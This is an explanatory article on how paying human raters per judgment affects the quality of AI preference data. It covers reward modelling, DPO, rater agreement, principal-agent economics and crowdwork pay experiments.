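# How paying raters per judgment changes the quality of AI preference data

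## What is preference data, and how are raters paid for it?

Preference data records which of two or more answers from an AI model a person judged better. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use this data late in training to steer a model that already writes fluently towards answers that people like. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The raters who supply the judgments may be contractors, crowd workers on a marketplace such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, or product users who click on the answer they prefer.

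Developers use raters because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's textbook on RLHF, adds that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Some tasks need no rater, since a program can check a sum or run a piece of code. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives examples of tasks that do need one, such as judging which of two poems is better, which explanation is clearer, or which tone is kinder.

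### One comparison

In MultiPref, a collection of about 10,000 comparisons, four raters judged each pair of answers. Each rater read both answers, picked one or declared a tie, and marked any winner as slightly or significantly better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a pair on which the raters split. The prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer is 356 words long and works through a numbered list of factors, beginning with style, while the other is 53 words long and begins by saying that it depends on the person's own taste.

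Other projects use different scales. Lambert describes a common five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work with no option for a tie. Most of this detail is dropped before training, which usually uses only the prompt, the two answers and a mark for the winner. Because the mark is relative, an answer can win even when both are wrong.

### From comparisons to a trained model

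To learn from such records, developers need to turn wins and losses into scores. The usual tool is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer to a prompt has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

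Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two points gives 88%.

A reward model learns to supply these scores. For every comparison in the data, training penalises it by −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer). Suppose the reward model scores the long necklace answer one point above the short one. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the long answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the short one. In the second case, training pushes the two scores together or reverses their order. After many comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a second penalty to stop it from drifting too far from its starting point.

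*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that uses the language model itself in place of a separate reward model. An answer's score is β · log(π(A)/π₀(A)), where π(A) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the answer, π₀(A) is the probability that the starting model assigned to it, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from the starting model. The full score has another term, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The developer puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains directly on the pairs, so that each comparison makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

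Both routes use only the rater's recorded choice as evidence, not how long the rater read or whether they read at all.

### Why a preference is hard to check

If a rater labels a clear photograph of a cat "dog", anyone who looks at it can confirm the mistake. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that preference data typically have no such "true label", because different raters may legitimately want different things. If one rater prefers an answer that lists every factor and another prefers one that gets to the point, both have done the job properly.

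Raters often prefer opposite answers. Zhang and colleagues found that they did so on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, a similar dataset from NVIDIA, not counting pairs where every rater saw a tie or only a slight difference. They then sorted samples of these pairs by hand according to the causes of disagreement, allowing several per pair. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while factual errors and garbled output contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. The researchers agreed only moderately well on the causes, but taste and vague prompts clearly account for more of the disagreement than mistakes do.

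Honest raters may also interpret the same question differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "helpful", which one rater may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as easy to act on. Each could be consistent and still disagree with the other two. They also draw on decades of survey research to argue that some ratings express no preference, since people asked about something they have no view on tend to answer anyway. Removing the least consistent raters from their data flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They do not extend their argument to all preference data, and accept that raters probably hold stable preferences where one answer is plainly better.

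Asking people to judge the same pair twice gives some idea of how stable their preferences are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their first choices. They picked the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but this is the pattern we would expect if many of the choices were close.

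Buyers often want raters to compare responses that are close in quality. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), the researchers generated several reports on each question and had raters compare only the best two, reasoning that a pair with an obvious winner teaches a model less. The judgments buyers most want are therefore likely to be among the hardest to check.

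### How often raters agree

Two raters choosing at random would agree on half of all pairs, and the lowest published agreement rates are close to that. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in chatbots, three raters agreed with one another on 57.6% of comparisons on average, and one pair of raters agreed on only 49.1%. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues had crowd workers rejudge 1,000 pairs from a public Anthropic dataset, and the new choices matched the original ones 59% of the time. For comparison, they cite a 2022 figure of 63%, which Anthropic obtained by checking its raters against its own researchers.

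In several projects, raters agreed with each other a little over 70% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI project in which raters compared summaries, reports 72% agreement. *WebGPT* (2021), whose raters compared answers that a model had researched on the web, reports 73%. *GDPval* (2025) had experts compare work from their own occupations. They spent over an hour on the average comparison and agreed 71% of the time. These numbers are only roughly comparable, partly because projects treat ties differently. For instance, *WebGPT* counts half an agreement when one rater calls a tie and the other picks a winner.

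Agreement varies considerably with difficulty, even within one project. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time on a shared set of pairs, and about 95% of the time on cases they had discussed. This increase suggests that some disagreement comes from missed details or different readings of the instructions, although people who discuss a case may also give way to one another.

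An agreement rate alone cannot show how careful the raters were. Suppose that for every pair of answers, 83% of people prefer one and 17% prefer the other. Two raters chosen at random would then agree about 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²), even if both judged carefully. Raters could also agree 72% of the time if the pairs had clearer winners but some raters guessed.

In the summarization project, taking the majority view of three raters on each pair raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers still usually paid for one judgment per pair, because three opinions on one pair take as much rating time as one opinion on each of three pairs.

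### Forms of payment

The table lists the main ways to reward raters. "Quality" here means the care and accuracy of the judgment, whether or not anyone can measure it.

| Form of pay | What triggers payment | Does quality affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | Each judgment submitted | No |
| Quota pay | Completing a set number of judgments | No |
| Hourly wage | Time worked | Not directly, though poor work may cost the rater the job |
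| Performance bonus | A good result on some measure of quality | Yes, as far as the measure tracks quality |
| Contest | A place among the highest-ranked entrants | Only if the ranking reflects quality; a count of votes cast does not |
| Random reward | Winning a draw among those who took part | No |
| Bounty | Delivering a specified result, such as a fault nobody had reported | Yes, since the result must meet the posted terms |
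| Tip | A voluntary decision by someone who received the work | Only if that person notices quality and chooses to reward it |
| No pay | Nothing | No money is at stake |

Real schemes often combine several of these. In *CRACKS* (2024), crowd workers marked geological faults on images for a base rate of $0.12 an image. The rate rose by a cent after every ten images over the last 160, and workers earned a $1 bonus for each batch in which their labels were consistent enough. A worker who finished all 400 images earned between $71.20 and $91.20, so the quality bonuses made up at most 22% of the total. *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021) describes a flat payment of $4.25 for a half-hour task plus two cents for each correct label, which works only if the buyer already knows which labels are correct.

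Piece rates can be very low. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) notes that Mechanical Turk's only minimum payment is one cent per task, however long the task takes, and that buyers can add bonuses afterwards without having promised them. De Langis and colleagues used quota pay, giving raters $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, which together contained about 3,000 to 3,500 words of prompts and answers. The 2020 summarization project and *WebGPT* both paid by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons a rater completed.

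An advertised hourly rate is not always an hourly wage. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* lists pay of $14 an hour for a task of roughly 30 minutes. If a buyer converts such a rate into a fixed sum in advance, a rater who finishes in half the expected time earns twice the hourly rate, and the arrangement is quota pay.

Some raters are unpaid. Chatbot companies sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better, and visitors to the public site Arena vote between the answers of competing models. Research teams have also used volunteers or rewarded labelers with authorship. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021), a survey of how papers that apply machine learning describe their human-labeled data, found 45 papers with original labeling. Ten rewarded the labelers with authorship, and four used volunteers or stated that they paid nothing.

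### The buyer, the rater and hidden effort

When one party pays another for work it cannot fully observe, economists call the first the principal and the second the agent. Liu and colleagues apply this model to preference data, with the company as principal and the rater as agent. The company benefits from better judgments but has to pay for them, while the rater gains the pay but bears the burden of the effort, which rises more and more steeply as the work approaches perfection.

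If the company could see the quality of each rater's work, it could write the quality it wanted into the contract and pay just enough for the rater to accept. In practice it sees only the judgments and the results of any checks it runs. Pay can depend on those results, for example through a base salary with a bonus for passing a test, but the rater still decides how much care to take. This is an example of moral hazard, in which the buyer cannot observe how much care the seller takes and the seller does not bear the full consequences of taking too little. Even a rater who would never deliberately cheat may stop reading halfway through an answer when tired.

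De Langis and colleagues recorded what raters read by blurring the text until the raters moved the mouse over it. Raters often decided before reaching the end of an answer, and they skipped more of the answer they rejected than of the one they chose. Some of this skipping is sensible, since the first lines may be enough to show that an answer is bad. Raters who agreed with each other had read almost the same share of the words as raters who disagreed (58% and 57%), so even a buyer with this unusual record of effort could not have used it as a simple measure of quality.

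A buyer of image labels can't see how much effort raters make either, but can catch a rater who is guessing by including a few photographs whose contents are already known. This is much harder with the necklace pair, because a rater who picks the short answer without reading either one submits the same record as a rater who compared both and likes brevity.

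## Why can a fee per judgment lead to careless ratings, and what do they do to a model?

Suppose a buyer pays $0.10 for each comparison. A rater who spends 60 seconds on each one completes 60 an hour and earns $6, while a rater who spends 10 seconds completes 360 and earns $36. In the extra 50 seconds the careful rater spends on each comparison, they could do five more and earn another $0.50. Doubling the fee doubles both incomes, so the hurried rater still earns six times as much.

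Long answers widen the gap. The two necklace answers in MultiPref total 409 words, which take about 100 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. A rater who read every pair of this length in full would earn about $3.50 an hour.

A quick judgment can be sound. If one answer is garbled, ten seconds may be enough, and an experienced rater may notice the garbling sooner than a new one. A piece rate pays the same for that judgment as for a guess.

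### What holds hurry back

The buyer can refuse to pay for bad work. If the rater lost only the fee for each rejection, the buyer would have to reject five out of six hurried judgments before the hurried rater earned as little as the careful one. But rejections also damage a rater's record, which can exclude them from later work. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recruited raters through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and admitted only people whose past buyers had approved at least 95% of their work.

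Losing access to a platform can cost a rater more than any single rejection. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, quote a Reddit user who reported earning almost $2,000 on Outlier, a platform for paid AI training work. The user described people who tried to cheat the system and then complained that they had lost their accounts and their pay. How much this threat deters raters depends on how soon the buyer acts and how much future work they expect. On a ten-hour job at $0.10 a comparison, the careful rater makes $60, which the hurried rater makes in the first hour and 40 minutes.

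Both penalties require the buyer to notice the carelessness, which is hardest when the answers are close. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues imagine an inspector who knows what share of people would prefer each answer. On three of four public datasets, even this inspector would need to examine roughly 100 to 500 of a rater's judgments to tell with reasonable reliability whether the rater had been fully careful. On the fourth, where most pairs had a clear winner, far fewer judgments would be enough.

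A plausible written explanation is weak evidence that a rater read both answers. Wu had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and then explain some of their choices. On 200 occasions, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They objected only 18 times. When they missed the swap, their explanations were similar in length and timing to explanations of their real choices, and many were vague enough to fit either answer. Some people may have chosen carefully and then forgotten, since the page showed only one answer.

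The remaining motives for rating carefully are conscience and interest. Many raters would be uncomfortable taking money for guesses, and some enjoy comparing answers, at least for a while. Economists often leave such motives out of their models, but the best-known argument against paying by the piece relies on them a good deal.

### Paying for what the buyer can count

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study jobs with several parts, only some of which the buyer can measure. One of their examples is a factory where managers can count the output but not judge its quality. They argue that a piece rate may then lead workers to produce more at the expense of quality, because it affects how workers divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

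In their simplest model, a worker splits attention between an activity the buyer cannot measure, t₁, and one the buyer can, t₂. For a rater, t₁ might be care over each comparison and t₂ getting through more comparisons. The burden on the worker depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, so attention given to one activity is taken from the other. Pay is αx + β, where x is measured output, α is the piece rate and β is a fixed sum. The worker does not mind working up to a certain total and needs an incentive only to go beyond it. The buyer values both activities, but the work is worth nothing if t₁ is zero.

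If the piece rate α is above zero, only speed earns money, so the worker puts all attention into speed and the buyer gets nothing of value. If α is zero, neither speed nor care pays more than the other, so the worker is willing to do as much work as they would without an incentive and to divide it as the buyer asks. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage with no piece rate, even if the buyer can measure output perfectly and the worker is happy to take financial risks.

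Two of these assumptions are too strong for preference data. A hurried comparison is rarely worthless, because the rater may still notice an obvious fault. Nor does every second saved come out of care. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula without these assumptions. When the buyer can count output exactly, as with comparisons, it reduces to:

best piece rate = value of one more unit of output − value of the care that the extra unit displaces

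Suppose one more comparison is worth $0.15 to the buyer, but the rater fits it in by reading the others less closely, which lowers their total value by $0.10. The best piece rate is then $0.05, and the rest of the rater's pay should come as a fixed sum. If the lost care is worth more than $0.15, any piece rate does harm. But if raters can speed up without reading less closely, for instance because the buyer has improved a clumsy interface, the piece rate can be as high as the full $0.15.

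The argument also depends on some people doing careful work without a specific reward for it. A fixed wage doesn't help a buyer whose raters would collect it without reading anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and that firms using them often monitor quality closely.

### A piece rate that worked

The best-known evidence in favor of piece rates comes from a job in which bad work was soon noticed. Safelite, the largest installer of car windows in the United States, moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates in 1994 and 1995. It paid an average of about $20 a window and guaranteed a minimum of about $11 an hour. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, followed 3,707 installers over 19 months. Because the company phased in the change, he could compare the same people under both systems.

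Average output rose from 2.69 windows a day to 3.23. After adjusting for differences between months and years, Lazear estimated the effect at 36%. When he compared each worker's output only with that same worker's output at other times, the effect was 20%, and the worker's pay rose by about 10%. Much of the remaining gain came from productive installers becoming more likely to stay and to join.

Quality might have suffered, but a badly fitted windshield usually breaks soon afterwards, and Safelite knew who had fitted it. That installer had to replace it unpaid and buy the new glass before taking on any more paid jobs. Under another Safelite system, a randomly chosen worker from the same shop did the repair unpaid. Workers knew whose mistake they were fixing, and they pressured colleagues who made too many.

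A careless preference judgment doesn't visibly fail, and a developer may train on it months later along with judgments from many other people and from AI systems. Liu and colleagues point out that the finished model's performance therefore reveals almost nothing about any one rater. Even if the model performs badly, nobody can trace the problem to a faulty comparison and return it to the person who made it.

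A piece rate also attracts the people who can earn the most from it. At Safelite, these were people who fitted windows quickly and well enough to avoid replacing them. In a rating job with weak checks, they could be people who are willing to guess. Lazear concludes only that the choice of pay system matters, not that piece rates are generally better. He suggests that some firms keep hourly wages because they get better quality or spend less on monitoring.

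### A model of the careless rater

To work out what guessing does to preference data, Liu and colleagues use a simple model. With probability η (the Greek letter eta), the rater judges a pair properly. Otherwise the rater flips a coin. If a share p of careful raters would choose answer A, the share who choose it in the data is:

ηp + (1 − η)/2

Suppose 80% of careful raters would choose A, but raters judge only half their pairs properly and guess at random on the rest. A's share falls to 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. A reward model using the Bradley-Terry formula learns a score gap equal to the logarithm of the odds. With careful ratings, that gap would be log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. With the actual ratings, it is log(0.65/0.35) = 0.62, less than half as much. A still scores higher, as it would if raters judged any fraction of their pairs properly.

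Real raters may skim rather than choose at random, and a skimmer is more likely to get an easy pair right than a hard one. In the golden-questions paper, Liu and colleagues offer a version that fits skimming better. It multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number between zero and one that represents the rater's commitment. The table compares the two versions at a commitment of one half.

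| Share of careful raters who choose A | Gap learned from careful raters | Gap if raters flip a coin on half the pairs | Gap if raters skim every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.97 | 1.47 |

Skimming halves every gap. Coin flips shrink large gaps more, because a quarter of the judgments go to B even when A is far better. A very bad answer then looks only moderately bad.

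A smaller gap is not always a problem. Sun, Shen and Ton argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) that a reward model mainly needs to put answers in the right order. If a developer uses it to pick the best of several answers, halving all the scores doesn't change which answer is picked. In reinforcement learning, smaller scores count for less relative to the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, but the developer can weaken that penalty to compensate.

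The more lasting cost is the number of judgments needed to find the right order. With n judgments, the measured share typically misses the true one by about 1/(2√n), its standard error. To put A's expected lead over 50% at two standard errors, a buyer needs about:

n = 1 / (η² × (p − ½)²)

For a close pair with p = 0.55, this takes 400 judgments from careful raters and 1,600 from raters who guess half the time, because halving η quadruples the number needed.

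At $0.10 per judgment, the 400 careful judgments cost the buyer $40 and the 1,600 hurried ones cost $160. Yet the hurried raters may spend less time overall. At 10 seconds a comparison, they finish all 1,600 in about four and a half hours, while careful raters at 60 seconds need almost seven hours for their 400. The buyer could cut the fee to $0.025, which is what a hurried judgment is worth if a careful one is worth $0.10. Hurried raters would still make $9 an hour, but careful raters would make $1.50 and probably leave.

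Buyers rarely collect hundreds of judgments on one pair. Sun and colleagues note that training data for reward models typically compares each answer only once. The reward model has to learn from many similar pairs, for example by finding that answers which admit uncertainty tend to win on a certain kind of question. Random errors can cancel out across these pairs much as they would across repeated judgments of a single pair.

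### How much random error a model can tolerate

Experiments on how careless ratings affect a model usually reverse some of the choices in a set of preference data and measure how much worse the trained model becomes. Their error rates can be misleading when applied to careless raters, because a rater who guesses still makes the same choice as a careful rater half the time. If raters guess on 60% of pairs, only 30% of the choices are reversed.

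An early experiment of this kind found that models tolerated considerable noise in their preference data. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained one language model to summarize posts and another to hold conversations. They treated a larger model's choices between answers as correct, and reversed between 5% and 50% of them before training with DPO. They then measured how often the larger model preferred each trained model's answers to those of its starting model.

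Up to an error rate of 30%, each additional ten percentage points of error lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model somewhat at 45%, the error rate expected if raters guess on nine pairs out of ten. At 50%, when the choices contained no information, training made the model slightly worse. These language models had 770 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, so the shape of the curve is more useful than the exact figures.

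Newer work with reward models also finds that moderate amounts of guessing do limited harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced varying shares of the training labels with random ones and tested the results on RewardBench, a public set of response pairs with agreed winners. With a quarter of the labels random, the reward model picked the right answer 80.4% of the time, close to its performance on the original data. Its accuracy was 75.7% with half of the labels random and 72.2% with three quarters random. It fell to about chance, at 53.2%, only when every label was random.

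Accuracy fell more on hard pairs than on easy ones. As the random share rose from a quarter to three quarters, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 87.2% on ordinary chat questions. On a harder set of chat questions, it fell from 67.8% to 54.8%, little better than guessing. Buyers who want raters to compare answers close in quality are trying to teach the model about hard pairs, so careless raters could harm their results more than the average suggests.

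Accuracy may also understate the damage from careless ratings. Wu trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on about 160,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, after reversing up to half of the choices. For the smaller model, reversing 10% lowered accuracy on new pairs by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. The smaller model's gap halved when 16% of the choices were reversed, and the larger model's halved at 33%.

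The coin-flip model predicts a similar result, with the halving point at 25% for very close pairs and about 15% for a pair that 95% of careful raters would decide the same way. The larger of the two models tested did better than predicted, which may mean that size helps, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Wu notes that commercial reward models typically have 7 billion parameters or more. The original data already contained errors before any judgments were reversed, so the total error rate at each point was higher than these figures imply.

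Wu tested whether such damage affects the answers that users see by generating 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and selecting the one that each reward model scored highest. The model trained on the original data then judged the selected answers. Selecting from more answers helped less as more choices were reversed, and didn't help at all when half were. Yet the model trained on half-reversed choices still gave its selected answers higher scores when there were more to select from, so a developer who watched only those scores would see steady progress. Statistical tests could detect the damage when just 10% of the choices were reversed, but they required training several models or having a clean one for comparison.

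The training method also affects how much harm errors do. Sun and colleagues simulated 40,000 judgments with error rates from 5% to 38%, making mistakes more likely on close pairs. Reward models based on the Bradley-Terry formula did better than simple classifiers when fewer than 10% of the judgments were wrong, but worse at higher error rates. The classifiers take one answer at a time and predict whether it won its comparison.

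These experiments suggest that a developer with plenty of data can tolerate a fair amount of guessing, but will have to buy more judgments and will learn less about close pairs. None of the experiments used judgments from raters paid a piece rate. The researchers chose the errors themselves and mostly made them random.

### Errors that more data makes worse

A hurried rater can pick the longer answer, the more confident one or the one on the left. This takes no more effort than picking at random, and it looks more like a real preference. These shortcuts favor the same kinds of answers each time, so the errors they cause do not cancel out.

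Suppose a fraction p = 0.4 of careful raters prefer the longer of two answers, and raters who don't judge a pair properly always pick the longer one. If raters judge a fraction η of their pairs properly, the longer answer wins ηp + (1 − η) of the judgments. When η is one half, that comes to 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 70%, even though most careful raters prefer the shorter answer. The longer answer takes the lead as soon as raters use the shortcut on more than one pair in six. If they flipped a coin instead, the shorter answer would stay ahead unless they guessed on every pair.

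More data only makes the wrong result look more certain. After 100 comparisons of this kind, the buyer's estimate of the longer answer's share would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. After 10,000, the margin would be about one point, but the estimate would still center on 70% instead of 40%.

A buyer can easily deal with one of these shortcuts, choosing an answer by its position. People are prone to do this without realizing it. In a psychology experiment that Wu describes, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and took the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none mentioned position as a reason. If the buyer puts each answer on the left half the time, as Wu did, a habit of choosing the left one favors neither answer and becomes random error, which more data can offset.

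Shuffling the answers does not correct for a preference for length or confidence, because these are properties of the answers themselves. The buyer also can't simply discount every win by a longer answer, since some raters may really want more detail. A preference for confident answers is riskier, because a rater who doesn't check the facts may choose a confident wrong answer over a correct one that admits doubt.

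Random errors may also push a reward model towards favouring longer answers. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original data to 0.29 with 30% of the choices reversed. With half of them reversed, the choices no longer contained any information about length, but the model still tended to rank longer answers higher, so this tendency probably came from the network itself. This suggests that when the real signal weakens, a model may rely on superficial features even if raters do not.

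Errors concentrated on close pairs can be especially harmful if they are consistent. Wu reversed the 30% of choices with the smallest score gaps and erased nearly all of what the reward models had learned, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest gaps preserved most of it. Gao and colleagues had tested errors that fell mostly on close pairs and found them no worse than errors spread evenly at the same overall rate. The results may differ because Wu reversed all of the closest pairs, while Gao and colleagues made the choices on close pairs more random. A rater who guesses does the milder damage, but one who uses a shortcut to settle every close pair could come closer to the severe damage Wu found.

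Researchers have developed several ways to repair noisy data. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares 13 methods for cleaning it, and *RE-PO* (2026) lists low-effort feedback among the problems it aims to handle. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), adapt DPO to tolerate choices that are reversed at random. The basic arithmetic of such a correction is simple. If a known share s of choices is reversed, and q is the share for A in the data, then the share among careful raters is:

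p = (q − s) / (1 − 2s)

In the earlier example, coin flips on half the pairs reversed a quarter of the choices and lowered A's share to 65%. The formula gives (0.65 − 0.25)/0.5 = 80%, A's correct share.

But if the same raters had been picking the longer answer, the correction would make the estimate less accurate. A buyer who assumed that a quarter of the choices were random errors would raise the longer answer's share from 70% to 90%, even though only 40% of careful raters prefer it. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) takes a more flexible approach, in which the chance of a reversal depends on the content of the two answers. Even so, no formula can tell from the choices alone whether raters prefer long answers or pick them as a shortcut.

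## Does a higher fee buy better judgments or only more of them?

A buyer who suspects raters of hurrying may try paying them more per judgment. A higher rate also raises the reward for guessing, but raters might take more care if the buyer pays well or if they don't want to lose the job. Researchers have tested these ideas on crowdsourcing sites since at least 2009, nearly always with tasks that have right answers.

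### More pay, more work

In an experiment Mason and Watts published in 2009, people on Mechanical Turk put shuffled traffic-camera pictures back in order at one of three pay levels, between one cent and ten cents a task. The pictures were two seconds apart, so the order was hard to work out when traffic was slow, according to *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*, a Penn Gazette report on a talk by Watts. People on higher pay did more tasks but were no more accurate.

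The Gazette describes the extra money as a bonus for accuracy. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) describes it instead as a fixed fee for each completed task. If the paper is right, the result is unsurprising, because the pay rewarded finishing more tasks rather than doing them better.

Mason and Watts offered a psychological explanation. When they asked people what the work was worth, their answers were always higher than the actual fee and rose with it. People seemed to use the fee as an anchor for judging what was fair, so those who earned ten cents felt no better paid than those who earned one cent.

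The form of payment mattered more than the amount. Mason and Watts also compared a piece rate with an equivalent quota, and the quota produced better work for less money. Quotas may help when the buyer can tell whether a job is really finished, because a partly finished job then earns nothing. But a rater can fill a quota of ten comparisons by clicking ten times without reading the responses, so this result may not carry over to preference data.

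Some buyers pay a higher rate per item to people who submit more items. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a project that collects questions for testing language models in many languages, pays contributors $0.50 a question for 300 to 500 questions and $0.70 for 1,201 to 2,000. Above 2,000, it pays $50 per extra thousand, or five cents each. It pays extra for covering several subjects and for exams that need manual work, but none of the pay depends on accuracy. That may do little harm when contributors are submitting exam questions that somebody else wrote. In a preference project, a rate that rose with volume would pay the most to the raters who rushed most.

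Paying for volume does not always lower quality. Fest, Kvaløy and colleagues (2019), in *Motivation and incentives in an online labor market*, had about 2,700 people spend ten minutes typing fragments of an old Latin text. Everyone earned $2, and some also earned one cent or five cents per fragment. Both piece rates raised average output by about 6%, from 22.2 fragments to about 23.6, while the error rate stayed near 1.8%. The researchers then told another 400 people that nobody would check for errors and that approval was automatic. Their work was just as accurate, and the faster typists were still at least as accurate as the slower ones.

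Fest and colleagues suggest that people took some pride in doing a decent job, which is encouraging for buyers. But typing offers few shortcuts, because a person has to look at a fragment to type it, whereas a rater can choose between two answers without reading either. The researchers also admitted only people with at least 500 approved tasks and a 98% approval rate, who may have been unusually conscientious.

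### An experiment in which higher pay improved the work

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), Ho, Suri and colleagues found that paying more could improve quality. They asked 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words with 20 spelling mistakes added. Everyone accepted the job for $0.50 before learning the full terms.

Ho and colleagues then assigned people at random to one of six groups. Two groups had no bonus, two got an extra dollar whatever they did, and two got the dollar only if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers had found. In each pair, one group was also guaranteed the $0.50 if they found at least one mistake.

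| Terms | Mistakes found, compared with no bonus and no guarantee | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | $0.50 |
| Extra dollar for everyone | 1.3 more | $1.50 |
| Extra dollar for quality | 1.3 more | $0.97 |
| No bonus, fee guaranteed | 1.5 fewer | $0.50 |
| Extra dollar for everyone, fee guaranteed | About the same | $1.50 |
| Extra dollar for quality, fee guaranteed | Not clearly different from the quality bonus without a guarantee | $0.96 |

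Without the guarantee, the quality bonus and the unconditional dollar worked equally well, but slightly under half the workers earned the quality bonus. So each additional mistake found cost the buyer about $0.36 with the quality bonus and $0.77 with the unconditional dollar.

Guaranteeing payment made people less careful, unless they were working for a quality bonus. Ho and colleagues conclude that people on Mechanical Turk treat even a flat fee as partly a payment for quality, because they fear that the buyer will reject poor work. A higher fee therefore gives them more to lose if their work is rejected.

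Fear of rejection can't easily explain all the results in the table. Among people with a guaranteed fee, who had little reason to worry about rejection, those who got the unconditional dollar found about 1.5 more mistakes than those who got no bonus. Other motives, such as gratitude or a sense of fairness, may explain this difference, but Ho and colleagues did not test it, and some people may not have trusted the guarantee.

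A second experiment tested whether people were grateful for unexpected money. Ho and colleagues invited 800 people to decide whether the pictures in each of 20 pairs were identical. Some people worked for $0.50 and some for $1.50. Others accepted $0.50 and then learned that they would get another dollar. The rest knew from the start that they could earn $0.50 plus a dollar for getting 80% of the pairs right.

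Both groups guaranteed $1.50 did better than the group paid $0.50, and whether the pay was a surprise made no detectable difference. The group offered a bonus for quality did better than all the others. The task was spotting differences between pictures, which is closer to comparing answers than proofreading is.

In *When Does More Money Work?*, Ye, You and Robert (2017) paid 152 people either $0.40 or $1.00 for two short tasks: clicking a button that kept moving, and taking a test of whether they had read some instructions. The better-paid group considered their pay fairer, and Ye and colleagues linked this sense of fairness to more clicks, but not to passing the reading test. However, the better-paid group clicked no more overall (the correlation between pay and clicks was −0.05), so the case for higher pay is weak even for clicking.

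Higher flat fees helped in the experiments by Ho and colleagues but not in the one by Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers had chosen easy tasks or given instructions that made the required standard clear, so people had less reason to fear rejection. A simpler difference is that Ho and colleagues let each person do the job only once, so nobody could hurry through it and collect the same fee again. In Mason and Watts's traffic-camera experiment, people could keep going, as raters paid per comparison usually can. Higher flat fees are therefore less likely than the proofreading results suggest to make those raters more careful.

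### How large a bonus has to be

Ho and colleagues offered proofreaders a bonus of 5 cents, 50 cents or a dollar for finding 75% of the mistakes that others found. The 5-cent group did no better than proofreaders without a bonus. Across all the amounts, each extra dollar of bonus was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found, though most of the gain came before the bonus reached a dollar.

This may explain why most of the bonuses in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) had little effect. They added only 3 cents to a 30-cent fee. Tying pay to other workers' answers did improve the work.

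A very small bonus may even worsen performance. As Ho and colleagues recount, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) gave college students 50 questions from IQ tests. Students offered a large enough payment for each correct answer did better than those offered none, but students offered a very small payment did worse. A common explanation is that a token payment weakens people's own reasons for doing well, such as enjoyment or pride, without giving them much in return. Psychologists disagree about how often this happens, and in the Latin experiment a piece rate of one cent raised output as much as a rate of five cents.

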